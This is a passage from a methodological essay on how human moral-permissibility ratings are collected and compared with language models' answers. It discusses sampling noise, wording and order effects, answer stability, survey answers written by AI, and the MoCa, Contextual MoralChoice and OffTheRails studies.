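Small samples cause more trouble when researchers turn percentages into labels. Nie and colleagues collected 25 yes/no answers for each story. They labelled the story "yes" if more than 60% of the answers were yes, "no" if fewer than 40% were, and "ambiguous" otherwise. A "yes" label therefore required at least 16 yes answers, and a "no" label required 9 or fewer.

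Consider a story on which the population is evenly split. The correct label is "ambiguous", but each sample of 25 people is like 25 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of getting at least 16 heads or at most 9 is

2 × Σₖ₌₁₆²⁵ C(25, *k*) / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.23,

where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people answer yes. So nearly a quarter of the time, chance alone gives this story a definite label, which is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". A model that correctly treats the story as a toss-up then loses a point for it. The opposite mistake is also common. If 70% of the population would say yes, the sample falls short of 16 yeses about 19% of the time, and the story usually ends up as ambiguous.

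Of the 62 moral stories, Nie and colleagues labelled 23 "yes", 10 "no" and 29 "ambiguous". If opinion were in fact evenly split on 30 of the 62, about seven of those would get a "yes" or "no" label by chance, including three or four of the ten "no" labels. With 100 answers per story and the same cut-offs, an evenly split story would be mislabelled only 3.5% of the time. Keeping the raw percentage would avoid the cut-offs, and Nie and colleagues also report measures that use it.

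Some newer tests of language models rely on far fewer raters. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three annotators choose an action in each of 100 everyday dilemmas and took the majority answer. Three votes between two options always produce a majority, even when the public is evenly divided. The paper's main measure instead uses a separate label for which option is better for the person described, and the annotators agreed on that label almost perfectly.

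### Wording

O'Hara and colleagues tested how much the choice of moral word affects ratings. Each of their 740 participants judged 15 vignettes, including three trolley cases, and rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each participant saw the same word throughout, and half saw "morally" in front of it. Averaged over all the vignettes, the ratings were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" made people 0.19 points more accepting, mostly in stories about disgusting behaviour.

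These effects are small, and O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different words. That seems fair for comparing overall patterns, but there are two reasons for caution. First, none of the four words was "permissible", and people do not always treat "forbid" and "not allow" as equivalent. Second, the wording changed the pattern in the trolley cases. When participants read the switch case first, ratings of "blameworthy" did not differ significantly between the switch, loop and footbridge cases, but ratings of "morally blameworthy" did.

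Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, suspected that some of the words used in moral rating questions make people think of the law. They showed 660 people three versions of a dilemma in which a small wrong prevents a larger harm. In one version the act was legal, in another it carried a four-year jail sentence, and the third did not mention the law. Average condemnation on a seven-point scale was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the law was not mentioned and 4.37 when the act was illegal. The law affected ratings under every wording they tried, but it explained about twice as much of the variation in ratings of how impermissible the act was (3.1%) as in ratings of how wrong it was (1.5%). This difference is plausible because "permissible" can mean "permitted by the rules".

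Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found that "impermissible" was more sensitive to the law only when they grouped the ratings by participant. When they grouped them by dilemma, the interaction between law and wording was not significant. They had written only five basic dilemmas, too few to establish that the result would hold for other dilemmas.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal also found that people judged the act more harshly when asked whether the agent *should* do it, or whether it was the best action, than when asked whether it was wrong or impermissible. They think that participants were protecting their reputations, since people who endorse sacrificing one for many can seem cold. A simpler explanation is that "should" is a stricter standard, because an act can be permissible without being required. A model tested with "should" and compared with people who answered "is it permissible?" could look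 stricter than people for the same reason.

### Order and framing

In O'Hara and colleagues' study, the order of the stories affected ratings much more than which of the four words was used. Average disapproval across the three trolley cases was 3.73 when participants began with the switch case and 4.90 when they began with the footbridge case, a difference of 1.17 points. The difference between the harshest and mildest words was 0.36 points.

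One might expect philosophers, who know these cases well, to be steadier. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people, in trolley cases, in cases of act and omission and in cases where luck decides the outcome. They followed this up in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other case, in which the agent either pushes a man into the path of a boxcar or drops him there through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 for extremely morally good to 7 for extremely morally bad, and the averages for the two groups combined were:

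| Act | Rated first | Rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping the man | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Ratings of the switch case changed most. People who had just condemned a push or a drop judged the switch more harshly, whereas people who had just accepted the switch judged the other cases only a little more leniently. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* lists several earlier studies with the same result for the switch.

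These shifts change the apparent size of the means/side-effect distinction. Among first ratings, dropping the man was rated 1.6 points worse than throwing the switch, but among second ratings the difference was 0.1. This comparison is rough because about half of the people who rated the switch second had just read about the push. The share of people who gave the push and the switch the same rating was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when it came second. For the drop and the switch, the share was 46% when the switch came first and 70% when it came second.

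Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that reduced the order effect. Among the 99 professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, but not reliably so. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems were no less affected.

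The order of the stories may affect people's judgements of cases more than the principles they endorse. In the 2012 study, philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect differed by 16 percentage points depending on the order, but the later study found no such difference (59% and 62%). It did find that non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine more often after reading about the push than after reading about the drop (60% compared with 50%). The doctrine treats the two acts alike, since the man's body is a means in both. Perhaps people who felt a strong contrast between their two verdicts accepted the first principle that seemed to justify it.

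Researchers should randomise the order of the cases, but the resulting average combines two groups that answer differently. For the switch case, the overall average is 3.7. People who see that case first give it an average of 3.2, and people who have just read about a push rate it higher. A model that answers 3.2 in a fresh conversation therefore looks too lenient compared with the overall average, even though it matches the average for people who also saw the case first.

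Phrasing can also affect answers when the facts stay the same. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a preregistered experiment in which lay people and moral philosophers read about Carl, who can divert a shark from five swimmers by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants judged whether Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others read that it would result in the fisherman being killed. Lay people were more likely to agree that he should when they read the first wording, while philosophers showed no significant difference. A more familiar framing effect, in which people take more risks when they read about deaths rather than lives saved, affected both groups. The philosophers' apparent advantage in the shark case would not be statistically significant after a correction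 for testing several effects at once.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that experiments which show each person only one phrasing can't reveal how many people a framing effect influences. Suppose 60% of one group approve under the "saved" wording and 50% of another group approve under the "killed" wording. This gap could mean that one person in ten would change their answer. It could also mean that 30% would approve only under the first wording and 20% only under the second, in which case half would change their answer. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by asking the same people under both wordings.

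### Asking again, and asking people to think

People do not always give the same rating when they are asked the same question again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had participants judge the same acts in a series of sacrificial dilemmas three times, at intervals of six to eight days. The correlation between sessions was 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some participants only shifted along the scale, and others reversed their verdict. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested 122 adults in two sessions and found a similar correlation.

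It isn't clear why people change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested three explanations, and Rehren reports that the data supported none of them. In an earlier project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), Rehren found that the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds in response to reasons. He also found that judgements about dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two standard questionnaires about moral values, so the changes are probably not due to the stories being artificial.

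Instability in individual answers matters less for a baseline that averages over many people, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. It matters more when a researcher wants to predict what a particular person thinks. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* raises this problem for surveys that collect people's moral preferences to build them into AI systems, since these surveys almost always ask each person only once. Instability also limits how closely any model could match individual answers, a limit that statisticians call the noise ceiling.

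Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether people give better or steadier answers when they think for longer. They told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first story instead of 49. They judged pushing and dropping the man somewhat more harshly, and fewer of them gave both of their cases the same rating (39% instead of 54%). But the order of the stories affected them just as much as it affected the others.

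That result is in some tension with *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012), which found that people were more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several if they did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short sums whose obvious answers are wrong. But a difference between reflective and unreflective people does not show how more reflection would affect any one person's answers. Instructions to reflect may also produce little reflection, as perhaps happened with the 15-second delay. So there is currently little basis for treating either slow or quick answers as the true human judgement and the others as noise.

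### Judging and doing

All of these ratings concern imaginary cases. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared an imaginary case with one that participants believed was real. Participants stood before a cage of five mice and a cage with one, and were told that the five would soon get a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. In this group, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of another group, who only read about the choice, said they would not press it. Participants' earlier answers to a set of ordinary written dilemmas did not predict who pressed the button, but they did predict some of what people thought and felt about the decision.

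Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015) found that differences in people's moral judgements of trolley problems were not matched by differences in their decisions when the consequences were real. Kathryn Francis and colleagues put people in a virtual-reality trolley problem and, like Bostyn and colleagues, found them more willing to sacrifice one person than they were in a written version.

One reply is that predicting behaviour is the wrong test. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) took up this issue in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, a commentary on the mouse study. People often do things they think are wrong and fail to do things they think are right, so a sincere permissibility judgement could still predict behaviour badly. Another reply is that the written dilemmas were about killing people, while the laboratory choice was about hurting mice. Someone who would never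 push a man off a bridge can, without inconsistency, see no objection to shocking one mouse to spare five.

The second reply explains why the written dilemmas failed as predictors, but not why twice as many people held back when the mice were imaginary, since both groups faced the same choice. The first reply explains that difference better, if it is right that people answering on paper report what they approve of, while people at the button do what they can accept having done. When language models are compared with people, both can at least be given the same hypothetical questions. A close match would be evidence that the model's verdicts resemble people's, but not evidence about what either would do in a real situation.

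### Answers written by AI

Some of the "human" answers collected online may now come from a language model, a problem that studies from before 2022 did not face. Of the Prolific participants surveyed in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes whole surveys while posing as a person with a consistent background. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless participants.

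Neither figure estimates how many ratings in a moral-judgement study come from a machine. A participant who only has to click a number has less reason to consult a chatbot than one who has to write a paragraph. Westwood showed that such a program can work, but did not show that many people are running one. Still, a program that answers surveys for money could easily complete a seven-point scale, and excluding people who answer too quickly won't catch one that delays its answers.

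The effect on a baseline is easy to calculate. If a share *f* of the answers come from a model that says "yes" with probability *m*, and real people say "yes" with probability *h*, the researcher records

(1 − *f*)*h* + *f m*.

In the invented case of Ines and the flooded street, 72% of people called her action permissible, and the model answered "yes" 5% of the time. If the model had written a fifth of the answers recorded as human, the baseline would be 58.6%. The gap between model and baseline would shrink by a fifth, from 67 points to 53.6, without any change in the model. Other models that answer similarly would also appear closer to human judgement.

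Ratings collected before ChatGPT's release are less likely to come from participants who used a chatbot to answer. Nie and colleagues gathered theirs in September 2022, two months before the release. Fränken and colleagues must have gathered theirs after June 2023, because they used a version of GPT-4 from that month to write their stories. Researchers collecting ratings today could question at least some participants in person, as Greene and colleagues and Knobe did, and check whether the online answers agree with those given in person.

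## Experiments that put the same permissibility questions to people and models

Researchers can compare a model's answers with a set of human ratings by counting how often the model gives the answer most people gave, or by checking whether the details that change people's answers also change the model's. In 2023, Nie and colleagues did both with MoCa, a collection of stories they took from psychology papers. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later studies still use the same measures.

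### Agreement in MoCa

MoCa, by Nie and colleagues, takes its 62 moral stories from four papers. In one story, the reader is an explosives expert about to demolish a skyscraper. A teenager several floors below is about to set off a charge by accident, which would bring the building down on him, the expert and a crowd of spectators. The expert can prevent this only by dropping a cinderblock on the teenager's head, which will kill him. Of the 25 people who answered, 18 called dropping the cinderblock permissible.

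Each story has a value on up to five factors. The three familiar ones are whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is evitable, and whether it involves personal force. The fourth is whether the agent is among the people saved. The fifth, called the locus of intervention, is whether the agent acts on the threat or on its potential victims. An agent who shoots down a hijacked plane before it hits a crowded building acts on the threat, while one who redirects it into a building with fewer people acts on the victims. In the skyscraper story, the death is an inevitable means and the expert is among those saved. MoCa also counts the cinderblock as personal force, although gravity supplies most of the force, so its definition is looser than the one Greene and colleagues used.

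A model agrees with people on a story if its answer falls in the same class as theirs ("yes", "no" or "ambiguous"). The chat systems could answer "not sure", which counted as ambiguous. The table shows the scores of five models and, for comparison, the score a program would get by giving every story the same answer.

| Source of the answers | Agreement on the 62 stories |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.9% |
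| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.3% |
| Claude v1 | 37.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 20.2% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 46.8% |
| Always "yes" | 37.1% |
| Always "no" | 16.1% |

GPT-4 scored highest of the models, but a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have beaten it, because 29 of the 62 stories are labelled "ambiguous". Claude v1 scored exactly the same as a program that always answers "yes". GPT-4's 95% interval runs from about 33% to 51%, so the ranking of the top three models is uncertain.

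The measure penalises models for giving definite answers, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4's answers contained no information. A model that always answered "yes" or "no", and was right about all 33 stories with a clear majority, would still score only 53%. Nie and colleagues therefore also analysed those 33 stories separately. In random pairs of one story with a "yes" majority and one with a "no" majority, GPT-4 gave the first a higher probability of "yes" 74% of the time, counting ties as half. A program that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

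The two measures can move in opposite directions. Nie and colleagues used an automated search to find a prompt that would bring text-davinci-002 closer to people. The best one told the model "James is a consequentialist" and had it answer as James. Agreement rose from 32.3% to 40.4%, but the figure for telling "yes" stories from "no" stories fell from 67% to 46%, slightly worse than chance. A likely reason is that MoCa has more than twice as many "yes" stories as "no" stories, so a prompt that makes a model say "yes" more often can raise its agreement without making it better at distinguishing them. People in the study were not simple consequentialists, since they overwhelmingly refused to kill five children in a wartime orphanage to save hundreds of others.

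One-line descriptions of a person also changed the same model's agreement, from 18.5% with the worst of 25 descriptions to 37.1% with the best, "Allen Lee is a really cool guy". That description has no obvious bearing on the ethics of killing. With 25 descriptions tried on only 62 stories, at least one was bound to do well by luck.

### How much each factor matters

To find out which details affected the answers, Nie and colleagues calculated the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, a measure from surveys that vary several features at once. For a factor such as inevitability, it is

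AMCE = average share of "yes" in stories where the harm is inevitable − average share of "yes" in stories where it is evitable.

Suppose that 80% and 60% of people approve of the act in two stories with inevitable harm, and 50% and 30% approve in two stories with avoidable harm. The averages are 70% and 40%, so the AMCE is 0.30. For a model, the calculation uses its probability of answering "yes". When the researchers sampled the chat systems ten times on a few trial stories, the systems always gave the same answer, so the researchers took one answer per story and counted it as 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" and 0.5 for "not sure".

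| Factor | Usual pattern in people | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Means or side effect | Side effects are more acceptable | No model showed a clear effect |
| Evitable or inevitable | Inevitable harm is more acceptable | GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude v1 favoured inevitable harm much more than the other models |
| Personal force | Personal force is less acceptable | Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo matched people |
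| Who benefits | Acts that also save the agent are more acceptable | Claude v1 leaned the same way; GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 leaned the opposite way |
| Locus of intervention | Acting on the threat is more acceptable | GPT-4 seemed to lean this way, but not clearly |

These comparisons reveal much more than a score of 41.9%. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo differed from people in how they weighed who benefits, as they were less accepting of harm when the agent also stood to gain. Many would welcome this difference, and Nie and colleagues suggest that we may want models to favour others in this way.

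The AMCE isolates a factor's effect only if the other factors are balanced, as they would be if a researcher assigned them at random. MoCa used ready-made stories, so its factors were not assigned this way. Suppose that people don't care about inevitability at all, but that personal force lowers approval from 60% to 40%. If eight of ten evitable stories involve personal force and only two of ten inevitable ones do, average approval will be 44% for the evitable stories and 56% for the inevitable ones. Inevitability then gets an AMCE of 0.12, even though personal force causes the difference. A model that ignores both factors gets an AMCE of zero for inevitability, so it seems to differ from people on inevitability when it actually differs on personal force.

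Nie and colleagues argue that stories from many papers with different aims should have roughly random combinations of factors, but acknowledge that their estimates may be biased. This argument is more convincing for MoCa's 144 causation stories, which come from 20 papers, than for its moral stories, which come from only four.

A factor's average marginal component effect (AMCE) is also averaged over the other factors that vary between stories. Using someone as a means matters more to people when the agent also uses personal force, so the AMCE for means depends on how many of the stories involve force.

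Although no model was found to distinguish means from side effects, the test could easily have missed an effect as modest as the one Cushman, Young and Hauser measured in people. If a chat model answers "yes" to half of 62 stories, and the stories divide evenly between means and side effects, the 95% margin of error on the average marginal component effect (AMCE) is about 25 percentage points.

It is also unclear whether the models recognised the distinction. In a separate test, text-davinci-002 classified excerpts from the stories. It distinguished means from side effects correctly 57.9% of the time, below the 62.5% it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. It did much better on personal force, scoring 72.9% against 50% for the same baseline. That model was weaker than GPT-4, but Fränken and colleagues later found that GPT-4 did not reliably keep means and side effects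 distinct when writing stories either.

The stronger models misread stories less often. Nie and colleagues took ten moral stories on which each of four models had disagreed with the human answer, asked the model to explain its answer and checked the explanation for factual errors. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo made none, Claude v1 made errors in two stories and the much smaller text-curie-001 in three. However, a model can repeat every fact in a story correctly and still miss that the plan depends on someone's death.

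### Changing one detail at a time

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compare each story with an altered version, which avoids much of the problem with ready-made stories. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, builds on a 2023 collection of dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". These dilemmas are less famous than the trolley cases, so a model is less likely to have learned stock answers to them.

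In one base scenario, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The consequentialist version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages screaming and pleading. The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family". In every version, the choice is whether to kill the leader. GPT-4o drafted the variants, and after manual review the dataset had 302 base scenarios, with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variants.

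Respondents here say what they would do, not whether it would be permissible. Someone might think killing the leader is permissible for anyone's sake but be willing to do it only for their own family. The relational results in particular may therefore not carry over to permissibility judgements.

A model's answer can depend on the format of the question, so Sauter and Schirmer ask each question in three forms. One has the model choose between options labelled A and B, another has it compare the two actions, and the third has it repeat the action it prefers. They put the actions in both orders and take ten samples each time, which gives 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 samples per scenario. The average share of answers that favour breaking the rule is the marginal action likelihood. The contextual preference shift is the difference this number shows between the two versions:

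shift = likelihood in the altered version − likelihood in the base version.

If a model chooses to kill the gang leader in 12 of 60 samples when the hostages are strangers and in 21 of 60 when they are family, the likelihood rises from 0.20 to 0.35, a shift of 0.15. The average shift over all scenarios is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), calculated here with the rest of each story kept almost the same.

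Averaging over orders cancels out some irrelevant response biases. A model that always answers "A" will break the rule in one order and keep it in the other, which gives a likelihood of 0.5 in both versions and a shift of zero. But this model then looks undecided, as does one that refuses to answer, because Sauter and Schirmer also enter 0.5 when a model gives no valid answer to a question form.

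Two further measures help distinguish reversals of firm preferences from reversals of weak ones. The flip rate is the share of scenarios in which the added details change the model's preferred action. An upward shift of 0.15 causes a flip if the model starts at 0.45, but not if it starts at 0.20. The boundary mass is the share of base scenarios in which the model starts close to 0.5. A model with a high flip rate and a high boundary mass may have had no firm preference in the base scenarios that flipped. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had firm preferences in most base scenarios but still flipped often, so the added details must have had a substantial effect.

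Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, which they downloaded or queried in November 2025. The newest included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the results may not hold for models released since. In the base scenarios, 19 of the 22 usually kept to the rule. Nearly all the models became more willing to break it in all three kinds of variant, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

The human data come from 132 volunteers who answered 20 of the scenarios, seeing one version of each. The models' figures below are averages by developer over the 108 scenarios that have all three variants.

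| | Stated consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| OpenAI models | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic models | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Meta models | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek models | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Qwen models | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| Mistral models | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.045 |

People's judgements shifted most when the beneficiary was someone close to them and least when the story spelled out the consequences. For most models, stated consequences produced the largest shifts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted more in response to emotion and relationships.

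The order of the human figures is uncertain. The 95% intervals are 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, 0.04 to 0.18 for emotion and 0.05 to 0.19 for relationships, so all three effects could be the same size. The volunteers were mostly young and European. They were instructed to go with their gut feeling, which Sauter and Schirmer suggest favours emotion and personal ties over calculation.

The scenarios probably do not explain the difference. The 20 scenarios used with people came from four of the moral rules (killing, depriving someone of freedom, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty), and for each of these rules the models' average shift was smallest for relationships. The models answered without first reasoning step by step, but that does not seem to matter much either. When Sauter and Schirmer turned reasoning on for GPT-5.1, its shift for consequences rose from 0.053 to 0.062 and its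 shift for relationships fell from 0.047 to 0.033.

The amount of added text could explain the models' pattern more simply. The base scenarios average 36 words. The relational variants add one or two words, the consequentialist variants ten and the emotional variants twelve. A model that responds to any extra sentence in favour of an action would shift least in the relational variants, as most of these models did. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test how models respond to morally irrelevant changes. Adding a sentence about the weather, or a reason against breaking the rule, would help to test this explanation. Some of the consequentialist variants also add a new reason to act. In the base version, killing the gang leader saves the hostages, while in the variant it may also prevent later crimes, and a careful reader might well give that some weight.

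Individual scenarios suggest other differences, although each is based on few human answers. When a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three kinds of added detail changed people's answers a great deal but hardly changed the models' answers. In scenarios about assisted death, vivid descriptions of suffering affected people's answers but not those of most models. When asked whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, people shifted moderately if the scenario included the harm a ban would prevent, while some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it.

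### Leaning towards inaction, or towards "no"

Models can also respond differently from people to the wording of a question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that models have a stronger omission bias than people and that their answers can flip with the phrasing of a yes/no question.

Researchers can easily confuse these two tendencies if they ask every question in the same direction. Ines, for example, can divert the flood from five people towards one. Suppose a model answers "yes" 10% of the time when asked whether she should divert the water, and 30% of the time when asked whether she should leave the sluices alone. The first result alone suggests strong opposition to diverting. If she should do exactly one of the two, the second result implies 70% support for diverting. Averaging 10% and 70% gives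 40%, so the model has a mild preference for inaction and a strong tendency to say "no".

This correction works for "should" but not for "permissible". Diverting the water and leaving it alone might both be permissible, so answering "yes" to both can be consistent. Answering "no" to both is also consistent if every option open to Ines is wrong, though few people would say that about a case like hers. A researcher can still reverse a permissibility question, but has to treat the two answers as separate judgements.

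In MoCa's sample question, respondents judge only whether it is permissible "to do so". Nie and colleagues noticed in a small number of explanations that the larger models tended to take a passive stance even when acting would have saved more people. Because the questions covered only whether acting was permissible, they could not tell how much of this came from a tendency to favour inaction and how much from a tendency to answer "no".

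Claims that a model has a *stronger* bias than people also depend on the unit of measurement. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, provide a good example, although their question was about blame and their models date from 2023. They gave GPT-4 a news report of a fatal crash caused by either the human driver of a semi-automated car or its automated driving system. An earlier study had put the same report to 325 people in China. Both blamed the machine and its manufacturer more than the human driver, on a scale from 1 to 10:

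| | Blame for the machine | Blame for the human driver | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Measured in standard deviations, GPT-4's bias is almost four times as large as people's, but measured in points on the scale it is only 1.4 times as large. The bias looks so much larger in standard deviations mostly because GPT-4's answers varied much less between chats than people's answers did between individuals. The difference in points is therefore the safer comparison, and for yes/no questions the equivalent is the difference in percentages.

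### Matching the level and matching the shifts

A model's overall closeness to people and its response to a factor are separate properties. In this invented example, the numbers are the shares of "yes" answers to four stories:

| | Evitable 1 | Evitable 2 | Inevitable 1 | Inevitable 2 | AMCE | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 | – |
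| Model A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 |

Model B's answers are closer to people's on average, but they are the same whether or not the harm was inevitable. Model A is too strict in every case, but its answers change with inevitability exactly as people's do. Adding 0.3 to each of Model A's answers would correct them as predictions of human answers, but no constant would correct Model B's, because they are too lenient about avoidable harm and too strict about inevitable harm.

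Sauter and Schirmer measured how well 22 models agreed with people on the base scenarios, using MoCa's three classes. They then checked whether the scenarios that produced large shifts in people also produced large shifts in each model. A model could match the average human shift and still fail this second test if it shifted in different scenarios than people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with people on only 7 of the 20 base scenarios, but its shifts had some of the highest correlations with theirs (0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion, where 1 is a perfect match in rank). GPT-4.1 agreed on 10 of the 20, and its correlations were −0.12 and 0.15.

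Their conclusion that the two kinds of agreement are "largely detached" seems too strong. Across the 22 models, the average of a model's three correlations itself correlates with its base agreement at about 0.6. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with people most often on the base scenarios, also had positive correlations for all three kinds of shift. Part of this link may be mechanical. If nearly everyone already favours breaking the rule in a scenario, there is little room to shift further, both for people and for a model that starts from the same place. Base agreement therefore gives some information about the shifts, but exceptions like OpenHermes and GPT-4.1 show that it can't replace measuring them.

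The human data are also very noisy. If the 132 volunteers were divided evenly, about 33 people saw each version of each scenario. The difference between two percentages based on 33 answers each has a standard error of up to 12 percentage points. For stated consequences, the measured human shifts varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so chance alone could account for nearly all the variation. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would then have a low correlation with these measurements. The shifts for emotion and relationships varied more (about 15 and 16 points), so some of that variation is real and a model could match it. A study with several hundred answers per version could show whether the low correlations are due to the models or the survey.

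Researchers can also change how strongly a model responds to a factor. Sauter and Schirmer recorded the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B (the numbers it computes while processing a text) on base scenarios and their variants. They averaged the differences between the two, giving more weight to scenarios in which the model had shifted more, and then added or subtracted multiples of this average while the model answered the variants. Adding it made the shifts larger. Subtracting enough of it removed or even reversed them, but also lowered the model's scores by one to three percentage points on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics. They demonstrated this in only one small model, but it suggests that a fault like Model B's might be repairable by adjusting the model's activations. Using the method to match a model's shifts to people's would first require a more precise estimate of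 the human shifts than 132 volunteers can provide.

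## Experiments that ask people and models what an agent intended

MoCa's permissibility questions can't show how a model interpreted the agent's plan. Fränken and colleagues asked people and two language models about both permissibility and intention, using a set of stories called OffTheRails.

### Eight versions of one story

Each story starts from a causal diagram with points for the agent's action, the harm and the good outcome. If the harm is a means, one arrow runs from the action to the harm and another from the harm to the good outcome. If the harm is a side effect, separate arrows run from the action to the harm and to the good outcome. Adding an outside cause with an arrow to the harm makes the harm inevitable. In stories about omissions, the agent does not produce the harm but could have prevented it.

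In the story of Noor, the architect whose park renovation deprives residents of the park for a while, these choices give four situations:

| | Evitable harm | Inevitable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Noor renovates the park, which would otherwise have stayed open | Noor renovates the park, which the city would have closed anyway |
| Omission | Noor doesn't stop a colleague's renovation, although stopping it would have kept the park open | Noor doesn't stop a colleague's renovation, and the city would have closed the park anyway |

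Each situation has a means version and a side-effect version, so each scenario has eight versions. GPT-4 filled in this template for 50 scenarios, which gave 400 stories. People rated 80 of them, the eight versions of ten scenarios.

The group's earlier workshop paper, *Off The Rails* (Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, 2023), did not control the severity of harm in the stories GPT-4 wrote. In one story, a teacher's new programme tires the children, while in another, an officer has a child killed to win approval for a military mission. None of the three factors clearly affected the permissibility ratings of 100 people, but severity did. Each extra point of harm on a five-point scale went with a permissibility rating 0.57 points lower. For the later study, the group therefore first had 80 people rate how bad the harms were, and used only mild harms paired with mild benefits.

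### What people answered

In the 2024 study, 100 people rated two statements about each story from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that what the agent did was morally permissible, and that the agent intended the negative outcome. The table gives the estimated differences in points on this scale, with 95% credible intervals. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the regression's assumptions hold.

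| Contrast | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Commission minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People judged harm less permissible, and were more likely to judge it intended, when it was a means rather than a side effect and when it was avoidable. Both results match the predictions, but the effects are small. The difference in permissibility between means and side effects is about 2% of the scale's range, compared with about 8% in Cushman, Young and Hauser's data.

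Fränken and colleagues predicted that people would find harmful acts less permissible than harmful omissions, and they write that there was no credible effect. But their table gives a difference of 0.08 in the opposite direction, with an interval that excludes zero, which is a credible effect by the criterion they set for their predictions. They may have meant only that the predicted effect did not appear. Either way, these stories did not reproduce the preference for omissions that earlier experiments had found.

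The workshop paper estimated the permissibility difference between means and side effects at 0.09, with an interval that just included zero. The later study obtained the same estimate more precisely. The intention results were less stable. In the workshop data, the distinction between means and side effects made a larger difference (0.33) than evitability (0.13), but in the later study evitability made the larger difference. Because the order of the two effects reversed between two groups of 100 people, it would be unwise to expect a model to reproduce it.

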